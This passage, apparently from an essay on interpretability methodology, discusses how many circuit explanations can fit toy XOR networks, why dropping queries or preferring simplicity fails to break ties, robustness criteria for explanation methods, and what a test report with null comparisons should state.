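Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, which can often be done in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so that it is 0, 1 or 2. If only 0 counts as "off", the neuron computes "or". If 1 counts as "off" too, it computes "and". They accepted every interpretation consistent with the other gates in the circuit, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit and about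 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers "yes" if only the first check succeeds. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and answers "yes" if either succeeds. When both inputs are 1, both of the first algorithm's checks succeed and both of the second's fail, so their intermediate results differ. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to fit them to parts of the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

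The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and accept that language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. Whether the explanations conflict also depends on how one reads the claims. "This circuit is sufficient for XOR" can be true of all 85 circuits at once. They conflict only if each is supposed to be the only place where the network computes XOR, which the test did not measure. The two algorithms are harder to reconcile, because they assign different intermediate steps to the same computation.

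### Why dropping queries doesn't help

A researcher with too many explanations might hope to get a single answer by asking for less. This can't work if at least one permitted explanation is exact, meaning that it answers every query correctly. Let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of exact explanations for a set of queries $\mu$. If $\mu'$ contains all of these queries and some more, then

$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu),$$

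because an explanation that answers every query in $\mu'$ also answers every query in $\mu$. Removing queries can therefore add explanations to the tie but can never take any away.

The network with the duplicate units $u$ and $w$, either of which can turn the output on, shows this on a small scale. The permitted explanations are circuits, and a circuit ignores any change to a unit outside it:

| Queries | Circuits without mistakes |
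|---|---|
| No intervention | $u$ alone, $w$ alone, both together |
| The same, plus setting $u$ to 1 | $u$ alone, both together |
| The same, plus setting $w$ to 1 | Both together |

If no permitted explanation is exact, dropping a query can break a tie for a bad reason. Earlier, "the output follows $u$" and its rival "changing $u$ makes no difference" had the same risk, and each failed on one query. If a researcher deletes the query that the first explanation fails, that explanation wins with a perfect score, although it is still wrong about the deleted query.

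### When simplicity doesn't decide

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed criteria of this kind for interpretability. But without interventions, the simplest circuits in the duplicate network are $u$ alone and $w$ alone. They are the same size, and exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats them alike can choose between them. Choosing the simplest circuit also rules out the one with both units, the only circuit consistent with all the queries.

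Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments either. Méloux and colleagues also question dismissing a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. Preferring short explanations is still reasonable if people have to use them, since people can follow only a few interacting parts at a time. But the fact that an explanation is easier to use is no reason to believe that the network works that way.

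### Realist and pragmatic responses

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do with their ur-explanation. A realist would conclude from the 45,500 interpretations that the tests were too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as that an explanation might have to account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. Realists can't ignore identifiability, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Such evidence may be infeasible to obtain in large networks, where some of the necessary searches are computationally intractable.

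A pragmatist judges an explanation only by whether it helps people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but adds that usefulness also needs a null comparison, because a probe that helps sort film reviews may work just as well on a random network.

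We find the pragmatic view convincing as long as people use an explanation only for the kinds of query it has passed. Two explanations of a network may agree only on the experiments that someone has tried, unlike the two versions of mechanics, which agree on every experiment. An auditor predicting a model's behavior in a new situation therefore can't treat the explanations as interchangeable, and should keep all the tied ones and check whether they make the same prediction for that situation.

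### Agreement in the right places

When nobody knows the correct explanation, researchers often check whether their results are consistent. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that agreement counts for little unless the method also gives different explanations when the cases are different. They propose two criteria. *Explanation method robustness* applies to one method at a time. If $X(z)$ is its explanation of case $z$, $d'$ measures how different two cases are and $d$ how different their explanations are, then

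$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < \delta,$$

$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) > \delta'.$$

An explanation method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different cases, at least with high probability. A case can be a single prediction or a whole network. Under *explanatory robustness*, several methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, and one method's explanation of a case should not match another's explanation of a very different case. Schuster and Boge would check each method separately before comparing them, because several bad methods can agree.

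Popular methods fail these checks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer, can look very similar for a trained network and one with random weights. Some maps also change when every input is shifted by a constant, even though the network's prediction stays the same.

The criteria need care when the explanation is about internal units. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing networks mainly by their outputs, but allow measures that include the architecture. If only outputs count, a network with a duplicate unit is identical to one without it, so a good method would seem to break the rule by explaining the two differently. It also matters whether one compares explanations or scores. Heap and colleagues found similar scores but different features for trained and random networks, so the method may be more sensitive than its average score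 suggests.

Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to test how often explanations that meet both criteria are correct.

### What a test report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating the task, the remaining error, the uncertainty, the null comparison, any tied explanations and the scope of the claim. An invented report on a sentiment probe might look like this:

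| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and inputs | How a named version of BERT processes English film reviews |
| Queries | Is this review positive, given the activations? No interventions. |
| Permitted explanations | Linear probes on a single layer |
| Error measure and remaining error | 18% of labels wrong on new reviews, for the best layer |
| Uncertainty | 16% to 20% across random seeds and samples of reviews |
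| Null comparison | 100 networks with random weights, with the best layer chosen in the same way. Their median error was 24%, and two did at least as well as BERT, so p = 3/101, or about 0.03. |
| Tied explanations | Probes on layers 9 and 10 do equally well. |
| Scope | Training made sentiment easier to read from the activations. The test doesn't show that BERT uses it. |

The paper argues that these checks don't have to take much compute. Shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require a new network, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already recorded. This is true of probes, but less so of methods that need a lot of training. Heap and colleagues' experiments on the largest Pythia model took about 70 hours per version on one processor, so 20 random networks would take about 58 days. A researcher with only enough compute for three null runs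 can't get a p-value below 0.25, and would do better to report the real score alongside the three null scores.
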